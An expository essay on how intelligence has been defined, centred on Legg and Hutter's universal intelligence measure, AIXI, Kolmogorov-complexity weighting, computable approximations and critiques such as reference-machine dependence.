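# Definitions of intelligence: optimisation, generalisation, flexibility and the control of future trajectories

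## What should a definition of intelligence do?

Intelligence usually refers to the abilities with which people, animals and perhaps machines learn, reason, solve problems and cope with unfamiliar situations. Psychologists began to test it in the early twentieth century, and computer scientists set out to build it a few decades later, but it still has no standard definition. Wang points out in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* that researchers who mean different things by "AI" have little chance of agreeing on how to build it or which benchmarks to use. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) wants the word to mean the same thing in comparisons between people as in comparisons between AI systems. Otherwise, nobody can say whether a machine is more intelligent than a person.

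### An agent in an environment

Most technical definitions share a small vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. If a robot vacuum cleaner is cleaning a two-room flat, the robot is the **agent**. It receives observations (a bump against a chair leg, a reading from its dust sensor) and chooses actions (drive forward, turn, return to the charger). The **environment** is everything the robot acts on, including the floor, the furniture, the cat and a door that draughts sometimes blow shut. A full description of the environment would state, for every action, what the robot is likely to observe next. The robot's **policy** is the rule by which it chooses actions, given what has happened so far. "Drive straight until you hit something, then turn right" is a policy. A rule that builds a map and heads for the dirtiest room is another policy, and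 it makes much more use of the past.

A **reward** is a number that scores how well the agent is doing at each step, such as 1 whenever the robot picks up dust and 0 otherwise. A **trajectory** is the whole sequence of states and actions over an afternoon. Two different trajectories can both end with a clean floor and the robot on its charger, but the robot earns more reward in the one where it empties its own dust container onto the carpet and vacuums everything up again.

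*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) formalises the interaction between an agent and its environment. The two take turns, producing a history o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂… of observations, rewards and actions. The agent is a function π that gives the probability of each possible next action, so π(a₂ | o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂) is the probability of action a₂ after that history. The environment is a function μ that likewise gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because nobody can explain a goal in words to a dog, let alone to an arbitrary machine, but a trainer can reward the right behaviour. The notation doesn't describe the inside of the agent, which might be a learning program, a program that prints the digits of √e or a person pressing buttons.

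### Three jobs

A dictionary definition of "intelligence" reports how people use the word, so it is wrong if people don't use the word that way. Chen gives the example of defining intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres. This definition is exact and easy to apply, but it has nothing to do with what people mean by intelligence.

A scientist may instead want to fix a quantity to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes pure stipulation, which gives a term a meaning without any commitment to earlier usage, from what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, which respects some central uses of a term and departs from others where that helps. Carnap's example, as Chen retells it, is "fish". The prescientific concept included whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower one that excludes them, so whales are not a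 counterexample to the new concept. Carnap held that an explication should be similar to the old concept, exact, fruitful (it should help to state general laws) and simple. Wang applied these criteria to intelligence and noted that they conflict, so every choice is a compromise. On this view, a definition of intelligence can be more or less satisfactory, but whether it is true has no clear answer.

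The remaining job is to pick out a natural kind, a grouping that exists in the world and that inquiry can discover, as chemists discovered what gold is. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts water and dogs with "round and green things", a class that includes Granny Smith apples and some tennis balls. Dogs share many properties beyond the ones we recognise them by, while round green things share only their shape and colour. To show that intelligence is a natural kind, one would have to find something else that the systems meeting a definition have in common, such as a mechanism or a dependable cluster of other abilities. However, *What kind of kind is intelligence?* (Serpico, 2018) concludes that there is no need to treat intelligence as a kind at all.

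A measure of intelligence can be useful even if intelligence is not a natural kind. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) defends its formula by arguing that it measures intelligence if intelligence is a natural kind, and that otherwise it still measures a physical quantity that helps to explain things. The first claim assumes what a critic would dispute, since intelligence could be a natural kind and the formula could measure something else. The second claim is fair, but it needs evidence that the quantity explains or predicts something.

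### Behaviour or inner process

Definitions also differ in whether they mention only what a system does or also how it does it. Wang describes any mind, human or artificial, by three sequences: its percepts P, its internal states S and its actions A. A purely behavioural definition needs only P and A. Wang calls the opposite extreme Structure-AI, which requires a machine to match the brain in all three.

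The standard objection to behavioural definitions comes from the philosopher Ned Block. A machine that only looks up answers in a gigantic table could in principle pass the Turing test, in which human judges hold typed conversations and try to tell a machine from a person. Legg and Hutter reply that a system that succeeds in a huge range of environments has the ability that interests them, however absurdly it is built. They leave efficiency out of their definition for the same reason. In their view, a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

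By contrast, *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines intelligence as the capacity of an adaptive system, with limited energy, time and memory, to acquire, compress and use internal structure that improves prediction and control. A large random table does not qualify merely because it contains many states. The structure need not resemble a brain, and it may be spread over a collective. This definition agrees better with the intuition about Block's machine, but applying it to a crow or a company's secret AI model requires finding out what is going on inside, which is usually harder than observing behaviour.

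### Psychology began with the tests

Psychologists had intelligence tests before they agreed on what the tests measured. Alfred Binet's 1905 test had 30 short tasks, such as counting coins and remembering digits, and compared each child with others of the same age. William Stern then introduced the intelligence quotient, or IQ, which was a child's mental age (the age at which the child performs) divided by the child's real age and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Modern tests have dropped mental age and report where a person stands in a distribution with a mean of 100.

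In the early 1920s, Americans argued publicly about intelligence tests. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, published in *The New Republic*, the journalist Lippmann (1922) warned against thinking of an intelligence test as a foot rule or a pair of scales, because length and weight are qualities that people have learned to isolate. In 1923 the same magazine published *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, in which the psychologist Edwin Boring gave a definition that is still widely quoted: "Intelligence is what the tests test."

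Boring defined intelligence as whatever an IQ test measures, as a stipulation meant to hold only until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. He called the definition narrow and wished that psychologists had picked a more technical word. As a claim about a natural kind, the definition would be circular, because the test could not turn out to measure the wrong thing. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, researchers need some independent way to identify intelligence before they can ask whether the test is valid.

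People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed to a general factor, **g**. In Boring's account, each small test draws partly on this common factor and partly on a special ability, such as arithmetic. When a tester adds up many small tests, the unrelated special abilities are supposed to cancel out, so that the total represents the common factor. Some later researchers defined intelligence as g. This definition is hard to apply to machines, because g is a pattern of correlations across a population of people, and nobody can find it by testing a single robot. A high score may also mean something different for a machine. Legg and Hutter describe a computer that is only a collection of special programs for tasks such as number sequences and verbal analogies, which could earn a respectable IQ while being almost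 useless at anything else.

The best-known attempt to state a consensus is *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994), published in the *Wall Street Journal* during the uproar over *The Bell Curve*, Herrnstein and Murray's book on IQ and social class, and reprinted in the journal *Intelligence* in 1997. It defines intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning quickly from experience, and that is more than book learning or skill at taking tests. Fifty-two professors signed it. Gottfredson had invited 131 people, of whom 100 replied in time and 48 declined. Of those who declined, seven thought the statement did not represent the mainstream, 11 did not know whether it did, and the rest had other reasons; four disputed the concept of general intelligence itself. The signatures show serious support for the definition,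 but they are weak evidence of agreement on it in particular, because invitees could not revise the text and the definition was one of 25 items, most of them about heredity, group differences and the practical importance of IQ.

### Seventy-one definitions

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) contains 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Legg and Hutter believed it was the largest such collection. Some of the definitions list faculties, while others are very short, like Marvin Minsky's "the ability to solve hard problems" or the psychologist Herbert Woodrow's "the capacity to acquire capacity".

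Legg and Hutter found three recurring features in definitions of intelligence. Intelligence is a property of an individual agent that interacts with an environment; it relates to the agent's ability to succeed at some goal; and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these into one definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...", and based their mathematical formula on it. They claimed only that some definitions are more concise, precise and general than others, not that theirs was objectively correct. The definition leaves out reasoning, planning and understanding because Legg and Hutter regard them as means to achieving goals, and an agent that lacked them would succeed in fewer environments.

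Legg and Hutter's definition is better read as an explication, in Carnap's sense, than as a survey result. In their collection, the word "goal" occurs in nine of the 18 definitions by AI researchers but in only two of the 35 by psychologists, who write far more about learning, adapting and judging. Several psychologists do express a similar thought with words like "purposefully" or "an end in view". But Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking" contains neither a goal nor an environment, and it fits Legg and Hutter's definition only if abstract thinking is treated as a means to success, which Terman did not say. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter derived the same definition from ten others that they had grouped together because they thought these took a similar perspective. Rosenbloom (2026), in *From Scientific Controversies to Structured Understandings*, even doubts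 that the existing definitions are all about the same thing.

### What to ask of a definition

Carnap's four requirements apply to any scientific concept, and Legg and Hutter use twelve for intelligence alone. Four criteria matter most for comparing the main proposals.

A definition of intelligence should cover humans, animals and machines. Wang argues that a definition that does not apply to an ordinary human is about something else, and that one based on peculiarly human traits rules out other intelligences in advance. A definition should also exclude some things, such as a program that sorts a list, which few people would call intelligent. Choosing a fair measure is hard even for animals. Rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through other senses, and if success were measured by number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

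A definition should also treat intelligence as a matter of degree. The Turing test gives only a pass or a fail, so it is little help in comparing two systems that both fail. IQ scores do come in degrees, but they are relative to a comparison group, and a group of machines would change with every new model.

A definition of intelligence should let us measure intelligence, at least roughly. Legg and Hutter distinguish a definition from a test by comparing intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, but nobody can check for every regularity, so in practice people run a finite number of tests. If those tests were the definition, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all, and it would count as random. This is a good reason not to define intelligence as success on a fixed set of puzzles, but a feasible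 test should still be able to approximate whatever definition we choose.

Finally, a definition should not assume the answer it is supposed to provide. Terman's does so plainly, because it relies on the term "abstract thinking", which is as hard to define as intelligence. A formula can do the same less visibly through its choice of tasks, the weight given to each and the criterion for success. These choices are unavoidable, but they become a problem when they determine in advance which systems will score highest, as when test makers reward only the skills they happen to value.

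Four competing ideas about intelligence address these demands, and the vacuum cleaner shows how they differ. If intelligence is **goal achievement**, it depends on how much dust the robot collects across many different flats. If it is **generalisation**, it depends on how little practice the robot needs before it cleans an unfamiliar flat well. If it is **flexibility**, it depends on how the robot copes when the door blows shut and its usual route no longer works. The fourth idea, which comes from a family of related proposals rather than an established school, is that intelligence is **control of trajectories**, so it depends on how far the robot determines what can happen, or is likely to happen, in that flat.

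## How does Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure work?

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's universal intelligence measure is the best-known attempt to express goal achievement as a single number. It grew out of Hutter's work on AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns to earn reward in worlds it knows nothing about. Hutter introduced AIXI in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), along with a formal way to rank agents by intelligence. In *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, Legg explains that if AIXI really is an optimally intelligent machine, one can turn the theory around and use it to define intelligence. Legg and Hutter sketched the measure in two pages in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005) and gave the full argument in *Universal Intelligence* (2007).

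Legg and Hutter started from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They used π for the agent and μ for an environment, but still had to define what a goal is, what counts as achieving it, and which environments to include.

### Goals become rewards

Legg and Hutter express every goal as a stream of rewards, each between 0 and 1. In their Two Coins Game, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land. A correct guess wins both coins, for a reward of 1 dollar, and a wrong guess wins nothing. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If they are biased, a player who keeps count will eventually notice and switch. The environment includes the payout rule, so specifying an environment also specifies a goal.

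When we compare agents by adding up their rewards, which one is better can depend on how much we care about the future. Suppose a quick agent finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round from the start, while an explorer averages only 0.2 for 80 rounds and then earns 1.0 in every round after that. The quick agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds. They draw level after 640, and after 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900.

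Reinforcement learning researchers usually handle this by multiplying a reward that is i steps away by γ to the power i, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 when it is ten steps away and 0.004 when it is a hundred steps away, so the agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter object that, whatever the value of γ, some tasks need a longer horizon. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. They also wanted a single definition of intelligence, and each choice of γ would produce a different one.

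They considered discounting by 1/i², which makes an agent look ahead in proportion to its age, as people perhaps do. In the end they chose something simpler and admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. An agent's value in an environment is then just the total reward it can expect there:

V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

E is the probability-weighted average over every way the interaction might go. The cap keeps the infinite sum finite and removes the need for γ, but the balance between speed and patience now depends on how much each environment counts. An environment whose rewards halve every round favours quick agents, while one that gives no reward for the first thousand rounds favours patient ones.

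### Which environments, and how much each counts

Intelligence is supposed to be broad, so the range of environments should be as wide as possible. As Legg and Hutter point out, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until engineers reworked it. Legg and Hutter chose all computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a program can calculate. They didn't include every possible probability rule, because most have no finite description and contain almost nothing to learn. Computable environments can still be random. No program can predict the tosses of a fair coin, but a very short one can output a probability of 1/2 for heads.

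There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, citing Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests rely on the same principle. If a test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but its next value is 58, which would be marked wrong even though the formula fits the data perfectly.

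Using Occam's razor can also lead to a fatal choice. In another of their examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" He hands over the note if the player says yes and keeps it if the player says no. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player is saying yes every time. But the player doesn't know that the man will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. A less intelligent player who never noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that a measure of intelligence should credit choices that were likely to succeed given what the agent knew, so agents that use Occam's razor well should do better on average, even if they sometimes lose.

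Giving success in simpler environments more weight is the most contestable step in the derivation. Occam's razor is advice about what to believe, so it doesn't by itself justify this weighting. The further argument is that agents that bet on simplicity do well on average only if simple environments carry most of the weight. That is true, but the weighting then makes the measure favour agents that assume simple environments are more likely. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor altogether.

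### Kolmogorov complexity and the formula

Legg and Hutter measure simplicity with **Kolmogorov complexity**, written K. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal computer, the **reference machine**. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A record of a trillion coin flips almost certainly has a high complexity. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits, so there are too few short programs to produce every string. Switching to another reference machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to an object's complexity, the length of a program that lets the new machine imitate the old one. Even that difference can change which of two agents scores higher.

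The complexity of an environment, K(μ), is the length of the shortest program that specifies it. This is different from its difficulty. Legg and Hutter imagine a very complex environment, full of intricate relationships, that is trivially easy because it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Go has short rules but is hard to play well. They weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about the world, and a hypothesis can be complex even when the best policy is to do nothing.

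The weight of an environment is 2^(−K(μ)), so every extra bit halves it. This is the probability of writing its shortest program by tossing a coin for each bit. The reference machine is of a type on which no valid program is the beginning of another, and this guarantees that all the weights together add up to at most 1. Multiplying each weight by the agent's value and adding up the results gives the universal intelligence of the agent, which Legg and Hutter write with the Greek letter upsilon:

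**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)**

The sum covers every computable environment with bounded total reward, which corresponds to the "wide range of environments" in the informal definition. V(π, μ) represents the "ability to achieve goals". The weight 2^(−K(μ)) has no counterpart in the informal definition, and most of the psychologists' definitions that Legg and Hutter collected don't include simplicity either. They added the weight because an infinite sum needs some weighting and because they regard Occam's razor as a part of intelligence that people use without mentioning it.

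*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) gives an equivalent way to read the formula. One can mix all the environments into a single one, ξ, in proportion to their weights, rather than score the agent in each separately. The agent's intelligence is then the reward it can expect in ξ. In effect, the agent is placed in an environment chosen at random, with simpler ones more likely, and doesn't know in advance which one it will get.

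### An example with small numbers

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/32 and 1/1024. A specialist earns the maximum reward in the 10-bit environment and nothing in the other two. A generalist earns 50 per cent of the maximum in the 2-bit environment, 40 per cent in the 5-bit one and nothing in the 10-bit one.

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
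|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 10 bits | 1/1024 | 1 | 0 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.00098** | **0.1375** |

The generalist scores about 140 times as much as the specialist, though it isn't very good at anything. A perfect agent would score 0.2822, so the specialist gets about a third of one per cent of the maximum. An agent that earned only 1/256 of the available reward in the 2-bit environment, and nothing anywhere else, would tie with the specialist.

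Real tasks have much longer descriptions than ten bits. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add about 10^(−301) to an agent's score. Complex environments can still matter as a group, because there are many more of them and their small contributions add up. But since the weights add up to at most 1, all the environments beyond some length together hardly count.

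### From random choice to a playground slide

Legg and Hutter test the formula by checking whether it ranks a series of imaginary agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random ranks lowest, apart from agents that try to fail. It does well in environments that reward every action, but it never exploits a pattern.

Deep Blue plays chess brilliantly but fails at almost everything else, so its score is very low. The French journalist Fievet (2005), in *Measuring the intelligence of a machine*, reported that Legg and Hutter welcomed this result because they see intelligence as a strong ability to adapt. They place Deep Blue below a very basic learner that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. In 90 per cent of rounds it takes the action with the best record for the current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it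 can learn simple regularities in a great many environments.

The basic learner can't connect its current action with its previous one. Legg and Hutter describe an environment with two actions, up and down, that gives a reward of 2^(−k) in round k if the agent has just switched from one to the other. The best policy is to alternate. An agent whose table covers the last two rounds can learn this, so Legg and Hutter rank it above the basic learner.

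An agent with a longer memory may still be short-sighted. In an environment modelled on a playground slide, an agent at the bottom can rest, which gives a reward of 2^(−k−4) in round k, or climb, which gives none. An agent at the top slides down in the next round whatever it does, and receives a reward of 2^(−k). Resting through the first two rounds yields 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and then sliding yields 0.25. An agent that aims only for the largest immediate reward stays at the bottom, except when it climbs by accident. One that adds up its estimates of the next two rewards will climb, and Legg and Hutter rank it higher still.

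The order is plausible, but Legg and Hutter argue for it informally, and their examples show why a proof would be hard. In the environment that rewards switching, the basic learner tends to repeat whichever action was last rewarded. Depending on how it breaks ties, it can receive less reward there than the random agent, which switches half the time. The rewards also shrink so fast that an agent that needs ten rounds to learn the pattern has missed 99.9 per cent of the total reward. An agent with a larger table also needs more experience to fill it. So a better learner doesn't score higher in every environment, and the ranking depends on its doing so in enough of the heavily weighted ones. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that it is usually difficult to establish which of two more complex agents has the higher score.

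Legg and Hutter don't know where people belong on this scale either. A person would quickly master the simplest environments, but much of the human brain processes information from the senses, and an arbitrary computable environment may contain nothing to see or hear. They suggest that some machine learning algorithms might do better.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

AIXI combines two older ideas. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff worked out an ideal method for predicting sequences. The method is to consider every computable explanation of the data so far, give shorter ones more weight, and discard or downgrade those that new data contradict. It covers only cases where the predictor can't affect what happens, such as predicting the movements of the planets. Legg explains that Hutter combined it with sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing a series of actions whose consequences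 are uncertain, to extend it to agents whose actions change what happens next.

AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, with a starting weight of 2^(−K(μ)). If the three environments in the table were the only candidates, AIXI would initially treat the 2-bit environment as 8 times as likely as the 5-bit one and 256 times as likely as the 10-bit one. If it then observed something that cannot happen in the 2-bit environment, it would rule that environment out. Provided the other two predicted the observation equally well, the 5-bit environment would now be the most likely, at 32 times the probability of the 10-bit one. Before each action, AIXI works through every possible future, including how each environment might respond and what AIXI would do next. It then takes the action with the highest average total reward across the remaining hypotheses.

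This procedure also determines when AIXI explores. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, that AIXI needs no bonus for curiosity. It tries something new when the information is likely to lead to more reward later, and it stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment.

AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence by construction, because the weights it uses as its beliefs are the same weights the measure uses for scoring. Its top score therefore isn't independent evidence that the measure captures intelligence. AIXI also isn't the best agent in every environment. An agent built for chess would start winning at chess sooner, because AIXI would first have to find out that it was playing chess.

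Other results about AIXI are more informative. Legg reports that Hutter proved it to be Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is a weak condition, since an agent that beats all others in a single odd environment also meets it. Hutter also proved that AIXI's behaviour converges to the best possible in any setting where a general agent can achieve this. No general agent can do so in some settings. For example, if the first move commits the agent permanently to one of two doors, and nothing reveals beforehand which leads to the reward, no agent can be sure of learning the right door in time.

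Some researchers made the stronger conjecture that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), this is false, because AIXI may never converge to optimal behaviour if its starting weights are badly chosen. An agent can therefore have the highest average score and still never learn to act optimally in the environment it is actually in. Adding a suitable form of exploration can fix this problem.

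Nobody can build AIXI, because no general method can determine which programs will ever finish running. This makes Kolmogorov complexity, AIXI and the measure itself uncomputable. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) describes a computable version that outperforms every agent whose program has at most l bits and takes at most t steps per round, but it needs time of the order of t × 2^l. For programs of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, 2^l is already about 10³⁰.

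Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as the end point of a continuum, on which they place artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly at the level of a median human and superintelligence above large, well-coordinated groups of human experts. They say they don't mean the score literally, and they couldn't, because nobody has calculated it for a person. They also warn against comparing AIXI with a trained language model. AIXI is a method of learning, so its proper counterpart is the model's architecture and training algorithm. Comparing AIXI with a trained model would require giving AIXI the same training data first.

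### What the measure leaves out on purpose

The formula has no term for an agent's inner workings or for how much computation it uses. Several of the definitions that Legg and Hutter collected mention limited resources, including Ray Kurzweil's, which defines intelligence as the ability to use limited resources optimally to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter consider such a condition either superfluous or wrong. They argue that it is unnecessary if every real system has limited resources anyway. They add that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent because they used too much computation.

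This argument's claim of superfluity is weaker than it looks. Agent and environment take turns in the formal model, so the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks. An agent that needs a thousand years to choose each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves in a second, although it would do much worse at a real-time task such as driving. The measure does count efficiency in learning, because an agent that needs fewer observations to work out what earns reward will collect more of it, even if it thinks slowly.

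Resembling humans doesn't in itself raise a machine's score on the measure. Legg and Hutter complain that a machine in a Turing test has to hide its ability at arithmetic and fake typing errors, which has little to do with intelligence. At least one human has failed such a test, because a judge thought that "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". Legg told Fievet that he and Hutter were trying to define a wider concept of which human intelligence is a specific case.

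### Objections of principle

When Legg and Hutter presented the measure at conferences, the most common criticism was that it was obviously wrong because nobody could define intelligence with an equation. They found this hard to answer because none of these critics would say what was wrong with the measure. The next most common criticism was that it was obviously right and already well known. Legg and Hutter concede that the equation follows fairly directly for anyone who accepts reinforcement learning as the most general framework for AI and adds Occam's razor. But not everyone accepts that, and they think the main task is to argue that the result deserves the name "intelligence".

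In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument, a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages perfectly by following written instructions. The person doesn't understand the answers, and Searle concludes that a computer running a program needn't understand anything either. Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding affects performance in any well-defined situation, their measure already includes it, because it covers performance in all such situations. Otherwise, they say, understanding makes no practical difference. They say the same about consciousness, emotion and free will, without denying that these exist. This is a consistent answer for people who want to build capable machines, but it sets aside the view that intelligence consists partly in understanding, so it won't satisfy anyone who holds that view.

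Another objection is that the physical universe might not be computable. Legg and Hutter answer that no known physical law is incomputable in the relevant sense. Quantum computers would solve some problems faster than ordinary computers, but an ordinary computer can calculate anything a quantum computer can, given enough time. If physicists discovered an incomputable process, one could redefine the measure around a stronger model of computation. Even without a new definition, computable approximations would remain accurate in a huge range of situations, so an agent with a high score would probably still cope.

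The cap on total reward can also seem artificial, because nothing in the universe enforces it. Legg and Hutter agree, but point out that the universe doesn't produce rewards either. A reward is an interpretation of what has happened, as pain is when someone touches something hot. That suggests that the reward belongs inside the agent, but an agent in full control of its own reward could set it to the maximum for ever, which they compare to taking drugs. A more accurate model would have three parts: an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that observes the environment and issues the rewards. The cap would then apply to the goal system. They included the goal system in the environment to keep the mathematics simple.

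The mathematical objection comes from David Wolpert and William Macready's "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that every search method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. If that applied here, no agent could be generally better than another. Legg and Hutter correctly reply that it doesn't apply, because they give simpler environments more weight. The measure depends heavily on this preference for simplicity, since without some unequal weighting there might be no general intelligence to measure. Legg and Hutter allow that a different theorem could still limit the scores of computable agents. If one did, and people scored above the limit, it would prove that something in human beings is not computable.

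## What are the objections to the universal measure, and can it be repaired?

Legg and Hutter complained that early critics would not say what was wrong with their measure. Later critics pointed out that nobody can compute it, that its scores depend on the choice of reference machine, that simple environments dominate the total, that somebody has to supply the rewards, and that an agent can think for as long as it likes without penalty. Some of these later critics, including Hutter, had helped to build the theory, and several proposed repairs.

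### Approximating a number nobody can compute

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) turned the formula into a test that runs on an ordinary computer, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They avoided calculating Kolmogorov complexity by choosing the bits of each program at random, which produces short programs more often and so makes explicit weighting unnecessary. They sampled thousands of programs this way, ran each one as an environment for an agent and averaged the agent's rewards. An environment that several programs produce gets their combined weight, not only that of the shortest, but simpler environments still tend to get more weight.

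This saves an enormous amount of work. The C-test, a 1998 intelligence test made of computer-generated sequences, had to run over 2 trillion programs to establish the complexity of a single 15-symbol one. (The C-test still has followers, and *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) presents a new version.)

Legg and Veness used BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, as their reference machine. They added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. They also discarded programs that needed more than 1,000 computation steps in a round, which left about 90 per cent of the programs. An extra bit at the start of each program determined whether the sign of its rewards was reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

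They tested six kinds of agent. Random ignores both observations and rewards. Freq also ignores observations, but it tracks the average reward for each action and usually picks the best so far. Q(0) and Q(λ) are standard reinforcement learning algorithms that estimate how good each action is in each situation, and HLQ(λ) also adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI, a rough approximation of AIXI, learns a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures. In trials of 100,000 rounds, the scores rose in that order, from zero for Random to the highest for MC-AIXI. Shorter trials lowered the scores, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because its complicated model is slow to learn, but the other agents stayed in the same order. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations per move consistently raised its score, while a longer memory seemed to stop helping beyond a certain point.

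Legg and Veness had expected this ranking, so it is more a sanity check than a discovery. They acknowledge that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct. The approximation also changes the measure somewhat, because it excludes environments that take too long to compute and replaces the cap on total reward with fixed-length trials. The experiment also does not show where people belong on the scale. In a related test by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, people did no better than a simple Q-learning algorithm, though Legg and Veness suspect that the test's small, random environments favoured algorithms.

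AIXI itself is harder to approximate. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that it is not even "limit computable", which means that no program can keep revising its guess at AIXI's next action and always eventually settle on the right one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) traces the problem to ties, because although it is easy to choose between two equally good actions, it is hard to find out whether they are exactly equal. A version of AIXI that accepts an expected reward within some small ε of the best avoids this problem and is limit computable.

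### The choice of reference machine

Changing the reference machine can add a constant number of bits. This is harmless in data compression, because eight extra bits make no difference to a file of a billion bits. It matters only slightly more in prediction. When Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence of bits, the number of errors it makes is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. A different machine therefore adds only a limited number of errors, however long the sequence goes on.

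In the universal measure the same constant appears in an exponent, so a difference of eight bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by 256. The specialist and the generalist in the earlier example faced environments with complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits. Suppose that on another machine the complexities of these environments are 10, 12 and 2 bits. The specialist then scores 0.25 and the generalist about 0.0006. The generalist led by a factor of 140 on the first machine but trails by a factor of more than 400 on the second, although no complexity changed by more than eight bits.

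*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) shows that for any environment, there is a reference machine on which that environment alone determines every agent's score to within an arbitrarily small margin. Using such a machine would ruin the measure. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) proves that for every deterministic agent in a deterministic environment, there is another that takes the same actions from memory, ignores everything it observes and earns the same reward. If that environment had nearly all the weight, the second agent would score about as well as the first.

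*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how the choice of reference machine can give AIXI a very low score. Suppose an environment has two doors, one leading to the maximum reward for ever and the other to no reward for ever. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. If rewards are scaled so that the best possible total is 1, an agent that takes the good door scores above 0.999 and one that takes the bad door scores below 0.001. No deterministic agent scores in between. AIXI can therefore be made to score below 0.001 by finding out which door it takes and making that the door with no reward.

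Leike also describes the range of possible scores on any given machine. No agent scores exactly 0 or exactly 1, because some environments always give the maximum reward and others never give any. AIXI has the highest possible score, and an agent that minimises reward just as expertly has the lowest. Agents that choose randomly between these two strategies can reach every score in between. An ordinary program can also come as close to the highest score as one likes by storing AIXI's behaviour for the first k steps in a table, provided that later rewards count for very little. Such a program needn't learn anything, which illustrates the AI researcher François Chollet's objection that performance can come from prior knowledge.

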